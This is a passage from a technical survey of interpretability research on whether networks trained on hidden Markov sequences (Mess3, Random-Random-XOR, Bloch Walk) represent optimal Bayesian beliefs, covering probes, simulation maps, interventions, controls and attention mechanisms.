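Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $T$ is the number of steps in each, and $\pi_t$ is the forecast at step $t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the expected extra cross-entropy loss from forecasting $q$ when the right forecast is $p$. It is zero only if the two are identical. For example, if a network forecast the observed frequency of heads, 3/4, after three heads and a tail, instead of the optimal 2/3, its loss at that step would be 0.017 higher on average.

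For bandits, where several policies can be optimal, Mikulik and colleagues use the difference in the rewards $r_t$ instead:

$$d=\Big|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^{\mathrm{Opt}}-r_t^{\mathrm{Net}}\big)\Big|$$

This measure is more lenient. A poor choice hardly affects it when little is at stake, and a lucky episode can cancel an unlucky one because the absolute value is taken after averaging.

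Both measures detect wrong answers, whether the cause is a wrong prior, too little memory or unfinished training. Because they average over typical episodes, they can miss a large error on a rare sequence. Behaviour can also be evidence against rival explanations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of 12 language models on HMM sequences with those of the optimal algorithm and several other known ones. The comparison ruled out one algorithm, but none of the others matched the models in every setting. For the two coin networks, $d$ is exactly zero, so behaviour cannot distinguish them.

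### Probing

To fit a linear probe, a researcher looks for the $W$ and $c$ that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|Wa_i+c-b_i\big\|^2$$

over $N$ inputs with activations $a_i$ and exact beliefs $b_i$. In the coin task, the counts of heads and tails can stand in for $b_i$, because they determine the whole posterior. The researcher then computes the same average on inputs left out of the fit. This is the mean squared error (MSE), and $R^2=1-\mathrm{MSE}/\mathrm{Var}(b)$ puts it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering with the average belief. Dai and colleagues report both numbers, because $R^2$ breaks down when the belief hardly varies. Even a probe with tiny errors can then have a low $R^2$.

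Held-out data guard against a probe that has merely memorised its examples. Shai and colleagues fitted their probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. But held-out histories can lead to the same beliefs as the histories used for fitting. Zero-One-Random, for example, has only seven beliefs, so the fitting data would almost certainly include all of them.

Both coin networks can pass this test perfectly. If the recording network stores each flip as a separate number, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the number of heads is their sum, so a linear probe recovers it without error. If the network stores the flips as the binary digits of a single number, a linear probe fails, but a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can still extract the digits and count the heads. A perfect score from either probe therefore does not show that the network itself has counted them.

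A linear probe can also miss a belief that is there. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights. It perfectly solves the Random-Random-XOR process (two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ), but its activations do not represent the belief linearly.

### Mapping states in both directions

The two-way simulation test asks for more than a probe does. It treats the network and the optimal solution as state machines. Each machine has a rule for its next state, $s_t=g(x_t,s_{t-1})$, and a rule for its output, $y_t=f(x_t,s_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the latest input. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a function $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ such that, for every input $x$ and every reachable state $s$,

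$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

One machine simulates another if its states can be translated into the other's so that updating a state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating it, and the outputs always agree. Mikulik and colleagues count two machines as computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

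The optimal coin predictor simulates the recording network, with a $\phi$ that counts the heads and tails in the record. The recording network does not simulate the optimal predictor. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead the optimal predictor to the same state, "two heads, one tail", but leave the recording network in two different states. A function gives only one output for each input, so no $\phi$ can map that one optimal state to both records. The counting network and the optimal predictor simulate each other.

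Real networks have continuous states, so researchers test for an approximate match. They run both machines on the same inputs and record their states. They then train a small neural network to serve as $\phi$, and calculate a state dissimilarity

$$D_s=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\phi(s^N_t)-s^M_t\big\|^2$$

and an output dissimilarity $D_o$, which compares the outputs of $N$ from its own states with the outputs of $M$ from the translated states. For $D_o$ they use the behavioural measures above. They do all this twice, once in each direction, and call the machines equivalent only if all four numbers are low. Kuo and colleagues fit $\phi$ on 300 to 1,000 episodes and measure on as many new ones.

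In tasks with actions, researchers must choose which agent generates the inputs that both receive. Mikulik and colleagues let the trained network choose the actions and pass the action–reward pairs to the optimal agent. Kuo and colleagues let the optimal agent choose, which they consider more stringent because the comparison then covers the situations that optimal play leads to. However, this provides little information about the network in states that only its own mistakes would produce.

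The coin example shows why the test needs both kinds of dissimilarity. Suppose the recording network stores 20 flips as 20 separate numbers. Given only the number of heads $h$, the best guess for every flip is $h/20$. The mean squared error per flip is then about 0.158, against a variance of 0.25, so the reverse map leaves 63% of the variance unexplained and $D_s$ is large. But $D_o$ is zero if the network forecasts by adding up its record, because the map preserves the total. For example, after three flips with two heads, the map returns the record (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). This matches no real sequence, but it still adds up to 2, which gives the correct forecast of 3/5.

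If the reverse map fails, the network keeps distinctions that the optimal solution drops. It can still predict well, because its summary is sufficient but not minimal. Mikulik and colleagues point out that nothing in the training of their recurrent networks rewards a minimal summary. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer with random initial weights gives different inputs different final states with probability one, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. The proof requires smooth components and does not cover rounding, but billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two inputs with the same final state. Every such transformer would therefore fail a strict reverse test. It is more useful to measure how close together two histories with the same belief end up, compared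 with two histories whose beliefs differ.

The way researchers prepare the states also affects the result. Mikulik and colleagues first reduce the network's state to its directions of greatest variance, keeping only as many directions as the optimal state has numbers. If the network stored the order of flips in the discarded directions, the reverse test would not detect it.

### Intervention

None of these comparisons shows that a network uses the belief that a researcher has found. For that, the researcher has to change it. If a probe reads the belief as $Wa+c$, the smallest change in activations that moves the reading by $\delta b$ is

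$$\Delta a=W^{+}\,\delta b$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, score the result with an intervention loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|\tilde y-g(b+\delta b)\big\|^2$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the network's output after the change, and $g(b+\delta b)$ is the output an optimal predictor would give with the new belief. The loss is low only if the network's output changes in the right direction and by the right amount.

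A good test for the counting network is to change the counts from one head and one tail to five of each. The forecast should stay at 1/2 but rise less after the next head. Editing only a stored forecast could not produce this effect.

The recording network can also respond correctly to an intervention. Suppose it has stored heads-tails-heads as (1, 0, 1), and a researcher changes the stored numbers so that the reading moves from two heads to three. The smallest such change adds 1/3 to each number. The total becomes 3 and the forecast becomes 4/5, which is correct for three heads. The intervention shows that the number of heads affects the output, but it doesn't show that the network has discarded the order, so only the reverse map can distinguish the two coin networks.

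An alternative is to copy activations from another input. Dai and colleagues choose pairs of sequences with different most probable hidden states, run the model on one and insert activations from the other. They replace the whole residual stream at one position, or only its main directions of variance, or make only the smallest change needed according to the probe. Replacing the whole stream is the least specific intervention, and it must succeed at the last layer because the output depends on nothing else. They found earlier layers where it fails. At those layers, the model does not rely on anything at the replaced position for its forecast, however well a probe can read the belief there.

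Showing that an intervention alters the forecast is not enough either, because almost any disturbance to the network would alter it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on HMMs with four hidden states. He grouped their activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a state. He then replaced an activation with the average of a cluster and measured the KL divergence from the forecast that the matching state implies. When the symbols were informative about the state, the correct average reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When the symbols said little about the state, the correct average reduced the divergence from 0.0393 to 0.0223, but the wrong average reduced it almost as much, to 0.0228. Even with informative symbols, a perfect network would not reach zero, because the target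 forecast is computed as if the state were known, while the average comes from inputs that leave some doubt about it.

Another control is a random change to the activations, equal in size to the intended one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that recommend options to a user. The researchers moved activations halfway towards the average for inputs associated with a strong belief about the user's preferences. This changed the recommendations, but adding a random vector of equal length barely did, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. However, the effect required changes at 33 positions and eight layers.

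Large changes can produce activations that never occur naturally, and Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such activations can trigger pathways that a network does not normally use. Copying a real activation from another input reduces this risk. A failed intervention can also mislead, because a transformer can still use information from earlier positions that the researcher left unchanged.

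### The reservoir effect

A recurrent network can preserve its history without any training. Take a single unit that halves its old value at each step and adds 1 for heads or 0 for tails:

$$s_t=\tfrac12 s_{t-1}+x_t$$

If the unit starts at zero, heads-tails-heads gives 1.25, tails-heads-heads gives 1.5 and heads-heads-tails gives 0.75. Every sequence of a given length gives a different value because the unit's value encodes the flips as binary digits. With 20 such units, each shrinking its old value by a different factor, even a linear probe could in principle recover all 20 flips, and so the counts, although nobody designed or trained the units to count.

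Large recurrent networks with random weights behave in much the same way, which Mikulik and colleagues call the reservoir effect. The name comes from reservoir computing, in which engineers leave the recurrent weights random and train only an output layer. *Echo State Condition at the Critical Point* (2014) describes a good reservoir as one whose states can be used to reconstruct as long an input history as possible. *Reservoir Computing* (2025) suggests testing this by checking whether the output layer can recreate the input from $k$ steps earlier. A reservoir works properly only if the influence of old inputs fades, so its memory is limited. In the halving unit, the first of 20 flips contributes at most two millionths to the final value, so a little noise would erase it.

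Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues both found that some untrained recurrent networks already had a low state dissimilarity when mapped to the optimal states. This happened because the networks' states held a record of the history, from which the map itself did the Bayesian calculation. Output dissimilarity helps to expose this, since an untrained network's own outputs are far from those that the optimal agent produces from the translated states. Looking at how the states change over time may also help. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found that the states of some untrained networks partly resembled beliefs, but that only trained networks had belief-like dynamics.

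### Controls

The obvious control for the reservoir effect is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. X did this for transformers. With informative symbols, his probe recovered the belief from trained activations with an average KL divergence of 0.0291, compared with 0.0319 from untrained activations. A plain list of the last four symbols did slightly better than either, at 0.0272. The probe's success is therefore no evidence that training produced a belief state, although the trained network may still have one.

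Shuffled labels answer a different worry, that the probe would have fitted anything. The researcher reassigns the exact beliefs to activations at random and fits the probe again. The set of beliefs keeps its shape, but its link with the inputs is gone. When Shai and colleagues did this, their probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is what a probe should do when it has nothing to find. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) turns the comparison into a score:

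$$\mathrm{PER}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

PER stands for probe error reduction. The corresponding score for classifiers is selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, arguing that a probe's score reflects the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as the representations it is given. With held-out data and fully shuffled beliefs, a probe can do no better than predict the average belief, so PER is close to $R^2$ and adds little to it. Shuffling also fails to detect the reservoir effect, because an untrained network's record of the history is related to the true beliefs but not to the shuffled ones.

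Shuffling across all positions can also make a probe look better than it is. In the coin task, the number of heads tends to grow with the number of flips. A probe that could read only the position in the sequence would predict the number of heads over steps 1 to 20 with an $R^2$ of about 0.38. Shuffling only among inputs at the same position fixes this, because the control probe can then use position too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to language models, where the success of an intervention depended on how far along a chain of reasoning it was made.

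A further control tests whether the probe's readings reflect more than the next-symbol forecast. For every pair of inputs, the researcher computes the distance between their exact beliefs, between their optimal next-symbol forecasts and between the probe's readings. In Zero-One-Random, the histories 10 and 01 share a forecast, but their beliefs are 1.22 apart. If the probe's readings for these histories are also that far apart, the forecast cannot explain the difference. On Random-Random-XOR, Shai and colleagues found that the distances between readings matched the distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and the distances between forecasts with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

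### Limits on the power of probes and maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. The proof covers comparisons that use interventions, so those comparisons also need a restricted map. But the paper finds no principled way to choose the restriction once maps may be nonlinear. Two-way simulation is vulnerable to this problem because its maps are neural networks with three hidden layers. This is a good reason to report results for untrained networks beside every result for trained ones.

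Even a linear probe can have too much freedom. Emneby and colleagues show why with a formula for the weight that a probe puts on each principal direction of the activations:

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along it, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.1 then gets a weight of 0.1, while a direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n=0.01$, both get about 0.099. A large weight on a low-variance direction is a problem for interventions because a tiny edit along that direction is enough to change the regression's prediction, and the network may ignore that direction.

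Emneby and colleagues tested this on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on the Mess3 process. Without a penalty, the probe's error in reading the belief was about a fortieth of a penalised probe's, but its intervention loss was 110 times as large, and steering with it had almost no effect. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of its squared weight. The unpenalised probe also read the belief better on held-out sequences, so testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that gives the lowest intervention loss. This uses the interventions to fit the probe, so a strict test would need new ones, although choosing among about a dozen penalties could hardly produce a hundredfold improvement by chance. Dai and colleagues restrict the probe more directly, by giving it only the directions of greatest variance,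 in some experiments just 8 out of 2,048.

In Mess3, the next-symbol forecast determines the belief exactly, and Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output. Their successful edits therefore show which directions the network uses for its next forecast, but not that it carries a belief forward. Showing that requires a process in which different beliefs give the same next-symbol forecast, such as Zero-One-Random.

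## Do networks trained to predict hidden Markov sequences represent the optimal belief?

In small networks trained on processes with a few hidden states, a linear map can recover the ideal belief almost exactly from the activations. This reveals less for some processes, because their next-symbol forecast already contains the whole belief. These experiments draw on theory from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much an observer must keep track of to predict a process.

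### The mixed-state presentation

An observer of an HMM updates their belief about its hidden state after each symbol. The current belief determines the probability of each possible next symbol and, together with the symbol that arrives, the next belief. The possible beliefs are therefore the states of a second HMM, called the mixed-state presentation, which generates the same sequences as the first.

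An observer of the Zero-One-Random process can reach seven beliefs, four of them uncertain. The observer becomes certain of the state after two symbols with probability 2/3 and after three symbols otherwise, and then stays certain. Three states are enough to generate the process, but an observer who doesn't know the starting state needs all seven beliefs to predict it. Shai and colleagues point out that prediction usually takes more structure than generation, because a predictor has to work out which state the process is in as well as know its rules.

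An observer who knows the current state of Zero-One-Random will also know every later state, because the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. A machine with this property is unifilar. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the ε-machine of a process as its unique minimal unifilar presentation, and its states are the causal states. If an HMM is not unifilar, even an observer who knew the state could lose track of it at the next symbol, and the number of reachable beliefs can be infinite.

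The Mess3 process is of this kind. It has three hidden states, each of which favours one of the symbols A, B and C. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the favoured symbol of the state it has reached with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other symbols with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Shai and colleagues set $x=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.85$, which gives these beliefs:

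| Symbols seen | Belief (A's state, B's state, C's state) |
|---|---|
| none | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| A | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) |
| AA | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) |
| AB | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |
| BA | (0.593, 0.355, 0.052) |

The order of the symbols matters because the process may have changed state since the older symbol. For the same reason, even an endless run of As cannot raise the first number above about 0.989.

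Each new symbol maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle nearer to one corner. The next symbol does the same to the result, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, with copies inside copies at every scale. The 59,049 sequences of ten symbols are enough to show the pattern in fine detail.

### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers for a million steps on Mess3 sequences of ten symbols. They then ran every possible input through it, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and used linear regression to map each set of 64 numbers to the exact belief. The activations formed the predicted fractal on a plane in the residual stream, and the regression's mean squared error was about 0.0004.

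Two controls suggest that the fractal was not an artifact of the regression. The error on held-out inputs was similar to that of the full fit, and shuffling the beliefs collapsed the plot to a point. Shai and colleagues also repeated the analysis at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, with the regression error falling along with the prediction loss. The comparison across training is the most important of the three checks, because the other two would not detect a reservoir effect.

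In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts repeated the experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as many training steps. Both the excess prediction loss and the probe's error kept falling, each roughly as a power of the number of steps. He then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Sometime after the first 10 million, the probe's error rose slightly and then seemed to level off. He suggests that a transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact belief and may settle on a nearby representation that it can compute. If training passes close to the exact belief on the way to that representation, the error will fall and then rise. A simple model of this process reproduces the shape of the error curve but not its values. Training may therefore converge to something slightly different from Bayes' rule, even on the simplest of these tasks.

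The fractal is weaker evidence of a belief state than it looks, because in Mess3 the next-symbol forecast determines the belief. With these settings, the probability that the next symbol is A is

$$0.114+0.659\,b(\mathrm{A})$$

where $b(\mathrm{A})$ is the belief in A's state, and the same formula holds for B and C. A network that forecasts well must therefore have the information in the belief, whether or not it tracks anything beyond the next symbol.

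This does not make the linear map trivial. A transformer's output layer computes the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, as a linear function of the final activations. The probabilities themselves are not linear in those activations, and neither are the beliefs. A transformer could therefore predict Mess3 perfectly even if a linear map from its final activations recovered the belief only approximately.

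Further results from Emneby and colleagues fit this account. Their unpenalised probe, which could not steer the forecast, read the belief with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. They also used distributed alignment search, a method that picks directions by swapping their values between inputs and checking whether the output changes correctly. A linear reading from those directions had an error of 0.0032 and produced a visibly distorted triangle. The penalised probe, which steered well, had an error of 0.0040 and a similar distortion. Some distortion is expected because, with three symbols, only two independent combinations of the activations just before the output can affect the forecast, and they carry logarithms. The sharp fractal from the unpenalised probe must rely on other directions, which the output layer ignores. The final layer therefore contains precise information about the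 belief, but the network does not use it in that form to make its forecast.

### Beliefs that share a forecast

Shai and colleagues' second process, Random-Random-XOR, is a better test of whether a network represents more than its forecast of the next symbol. The process generates two random bits and then a third that depends on them, so it has five hidden states: the first bit is due, the first bit was 0, the first bit was 1, a 0 is due, or a 1 is due. In each of the first three states, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the states lead to different futures.

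An observer who joins the sequence at an unknown point learns slowly. After the first symbol, the next is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first two symbols are 00, there is a one-third chance that they were the two random bits, in which case a 0 must follow. Otherwise the next symbol is random. The probability of a 0 is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. An observer can reach 36 different beliefs, and many of them share a forecast for the next symbol.

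Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and looked for the 36 beliefs. They could not recover them well from the final layer or any other single layer, only from the residual streams of all the layers joined into one vector. The probe recovered more than the forecast, since the distances between its outputs matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) far better than those between forecasts ($R^2$ = 0.31). In Mess3, they matched both well.

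The final layer was expected to lose some of the distinctions between beliefs. Its output is used only to predict the next symbol, so two beliefs with the same forecast can merge there without making the prediction worse. A researcher who examined only that layer would wrongly conclude that the network had no belief state. The theory does not explain why the beliefs are spread over several layers rather than complete in one.

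The Random-Random-XOR result is more important than the fractal, but it has weaker controls. Joining four layers gives the probe at least 256 numbers to work with, while the process can produce fewer than 1,300 different sequences of up to ten symbols, so the probe can fit many patterns. Shai and colleagues describe cross-validation and shuffling only for Mess3. However, they show for both processes that the probe's error fell as the network's forecasts improved, which would be unlikely if the fit came from the probe alone. An untrained network with all its layers joined would have been a useful comparison.

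### How attention approximates the update

These experiments show that the network's activations contain information about the optimal belief, but not how the network computes it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer has a circuit for Bayesian updating. There is reason to doubt that it could have one in the usual sense, because each Bayesian update starts from the previous belief, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions at once and so cannot use its own output from the previous position.

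Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a transformer could do instead. They trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many different values of $x$ and $\alpha$. At position $t$, an attention head adds the sum

$$\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,v_s$$

to the residual stream. The vector $v_s$ comes from position $s$, and $A_{t,s}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to it. The attention weights are never negative and add up to one. In the first layer, $v_s$ can reflect only the symbol at position $s$ and the position itself, since no information has yet moved between positions. The head can therefore only add up what each symbol indicates on its own. Piotrowski and colleagues call the result a constrained belief:

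$$r_t=\pi+\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}\left(\frac{\pi\,T^{(x_{t-n})}\,T^{n}}{\pi\,T^{(x_{t-n})}\mathbf 1}-\pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbol, $T^{(x)}$ is the table for symbol $x$, and $T$ is the sum of all the tables, which moves a belief forward one step without an observation. The vector $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the symbol. The fraction is the belief of someone who saw only the symbol from $n$ steps ago. Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the shift that this symbol causes, and the equation adds up the shifts.

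For Mess3 with $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, one of the settings that they examined, the constrained belief is close to the true one:

| Symbols seen | Full Bayesian belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| AA | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) |
| AAA | (0.788, 0.106, 0.106) | (0.827, 0.086, 0.086) |
| AB | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) |

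The constrained belief changes too much when a symbol repeats. An observer learns less from a second A than from the first, because the first has already made A's state likely, but the sum doesn't account for this. With the settings Shai and colleagues used, the constrained "probability" of A's state after AA is 1.29. The feedforward layer that follows attention must correct such errors. It processes each position separately, but it can transform the activations nonlinearly, which a weighted sum cannot do.

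If this account is right, the activations between attention and the feedforward layer should form a different fractal from the true belief geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues found that they did, and that the activations formed the true belief geometry after the feedforward layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using the exact beliefs, so the result doesn't rest on the low-variance directions that Emneby and colleagues warn about. However, the evidence that the fractals match is mainly visual. The constrained fractal fits closely for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually less well outside that range.

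The equation also predicts the attention weights. In Mess3, each step without an observation multiplies a shift by $1-3x$, so a symbol $n$ steps back should receive attention in proportion to $(1-3x)^n$, whichever symbol it is. With $x=0.15$, each step back should multiply the weight by 0.55. The trained network's attention decayed in this way and depended little on the symbols. The vectors $v_s$ formed three clusters, one for each symbol, that pointed towards the corners of a triangle. However, the initial vectors of the first two positions had the opposite sign to the one predicted, which Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain.

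In their most demanding test, Piotrowski and colleagues used values of $x$ above 1/3, which make $1-3x$ negative. At $x=0.5$, for example, the process always leaves its current state. Evidence that it was in A's state one step ago is therefore evidence against that state now, while evidence that it was there two steps ago counts in favour. A single attention head can't reproduce this alternation because its weights can't be negative, but two heads can if one adds a symbol's vector and the other adds the opposite vector. One-head transformers forecast these processes worse and formed an incomplete belief geometry, while two-head transformers succeeded, with the heads taking the separate roles that the theory predicts. This is more convincing than a good visual fit because the theory identified in advance which networks would fail and what would fix them.

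These transformers therefore approximate the right belief without updating it step by step, as an observer would. In a one-layer transformer, attention reads the earlier positions before the network has formed any belief there, so the network computes its approximation afresh at each position from all the symbols in view. In a deeper transformer, a later layer can also read what an earlier layer computed at previous positions. Piotrowski and colleagues did not analyse deeper transformers, and they note that their correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads.

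### When the belief is not a probability distribution

If activations represent beliefs over hidden states, they should lie in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in a particular state. Simplex, a research organisation where several of these researchers work, found this oddly restrictive because a residual stream can hold any numbers. It also noted that some processes can't be described exactly with finitely many hidden states but do have a short exact description of another kind.

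A generalised HMM uses the same update rule as an HMM, but the entries of the belief $b$ and of the tables $T^{(x)}$ need not be probabilities. They may be any real numbers, even negative ones, as long as every sequence of symbols still gets a probability between 0 and 1. The vector $b$ no longer lists the probabilities of hidden states, but it still determines the probability of every possible future. Some generalised HMMs correspond to a small quantum system, such as a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. A qubit has a continuum of states of certainty, which form the surface of a ball, whereas an HMM with three states has only three. Other generalised HMMs do not correspond to any known physics, and researchers call them post-quantum. The terms "quantum" and "post-quantum" refer only to the mathematics, as the data are ordinary sequences of symbols and the networks run on ordinary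 computers.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on the Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon processes. A single qubit can generate the Bloch Walk, which has four symbols, but no HMM with finitely many states can. The beliefs for this process fill part of a disc, a slice through the qubit's Bloch ball. A three-dimensional generalised HMM can generate the Moon process, but no finite HMM or finite quantum system can. The beliefs for the Moon process lie along curves.

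For each process, a linear map from the layers' joined activations recovered the predicted shape. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of recovered beliefs with the exact angles and found an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00 for both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Two other recurrent architectures gave similar shapes. Untrained networks fitted poorly on all three processes. On the Bloch Walk, training reduced the error by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 passes. The original Mess3 experiment lacked this explicit comparison between trained and untrained networks. X's transformers had shown much less difference between trained and untrained activations, so researchers need to run this control for each process.

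Riechers and colleagues also tested whether the networks might have learned an ordinary approximation instead, using a classical model that tracks only the last three symbols. Its beliefs matched the networks' activations much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. The networks therefore do not simply sort histories by their last three symbols. But this model is a weak comparison, because it gives each three-symbol history its own state and treats all these states as equally different, even if they lead to nearly the same future. A classical HMM fitted to the data, with perhaps ten or twenty states, would group histories with similar futures and might come much closer. The experiment shows that the compact description fits very well, but it does not show that every finite classical description fits badly.

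These results change what "belief" should mean here, because the numbers recovered in the Bloch Walk and Moon experiments are not probabilities of hidden states. In all three processes, histories with similar distributions over futures have nearby activations. If one belief vector is a weighted mixture of two others, its distribution over futures is the same mixture of theirs. This relationship helps explain how a network trained only on symbols could learn the geometry of an HMM without being given the HMM. The data alone determine the distributions over futures, and for a minimal HMM the hidden-state probabilities are just one set of coordinates for them. A linear probe can convert one set of coordinates to another, so it cannot show that a network represents hidden-state probabilities in particular.

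### Several hidden variables at once

Realistic data have many hidden causes, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of causes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a network handles this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five small processes in parallel, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 symbols. The transformer received each symbol as an arbitrary number, which did not indicate that the symbol stood for five separate outputs.

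Two arrangements would preserve all the information. A joint representation assigns a probability to every combination of hidden states, which takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions. A factored representation keeps a separate two-dimensional belief for each of the five processes, which takes only 10. The factored representation loses no information if the processes are independent, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. This is also true when one process influences another, as long as each observed symbol leaves the beliefs about them independent.

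The transformers learned the factored version. It took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in their activations before training, and 11 afterwards. The factored hypothesis predicts 10 and the joint hypothesis predicts 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of room doesn't explain the outcome.

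To find out how the network arranged the five beliefs, the researchers varied the outputs of one process while holding the other four fixed, and measured the directions in which the network's activations changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces are nearly orthogonal but overlap slightly. The separation begins at the first step, where the network converts each symbol to a vector. The table of these vectors had only about 12 significant dimensions, consistent with two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

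They then made the factored representation imperfect by replacing each symbol with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. If a symbol would be surprising given what the observer believes about one process, it is more likely to be noise, so it should also count for less as evidence about the other four. Five separate beliefs cannot represent this dependence. The transformers' representations nevertheless collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level tested. They stayed there at low noise, but at high noise they later expanded into more dimensions and the forecasts improved. The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even where it reduces accuracy.

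Part of this bias may come from the output layer. When the processes are independent, the logarithm of a combined symbol's probability is the sum of five separate logarithms, and a transformer's output layer computes such sums. Twelve dimensions are enough for this, close to the number the experiment found. As with Mess3, the next-symbol forecast for each process determines the belief about it, so the experiment shows how a network arranges its information but not that it tracks anything beyond the next symbol. Recurrent networks, especially the larger ones, factored less cleanly.

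Each belief in these networks occupies a plane, and activations can fall almost anywhere on it. This conflicts with the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, which express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. All the processes are also tiny compared with language, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies the same question in sequences that resemble ordinary writing.

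### Is the result surprising?

When Shai and colleagues announced the Mess3 result on an online forum, one reader objected that it was inevitable. An ideal forecast depends on the posterior over hidden states. A predictor's new state depends only on its old state and the latest symbol, so to keep forecasting well, it must carry the posterior in its state at every step. The reader linked this to the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which says roughly that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Others added that any system that tracks an HMM by Bayes' rule will produce the fractal, so finding it shows only that the network represents the three probabilities linearly. Another reader observed that in Mess3 the belief and the forecast are linear functions of each other, so recovering one with a probe also recovers the other.

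Shai replied that the recovered shape differs from both the structure of the process and the next-symbol forecast, which are what people usually expect a network to learn. The process has only three states, and in general several beliefs can share the same forecast. He also regarded the linear form as a discovery, and the first critic agreed that this part was new, though not necessarily surprising.

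The objection is strongest for recurrent networks, whose state is their only memory. It does not carry over to transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that a next-symbol predictor can be perfect even if the vector it passes to its output layer is not a belief state, meaning a vector from which one could generate the whole future correctly. Suppose the only possible sequences are ACA and BCB. The second symbol is always C, so after the first symbol the network can pass the same vector to its output layer in both cases. That vector doesn't show whether the third symbol will be A or B, but the network can look back at the first symbol when it has to predict the third.

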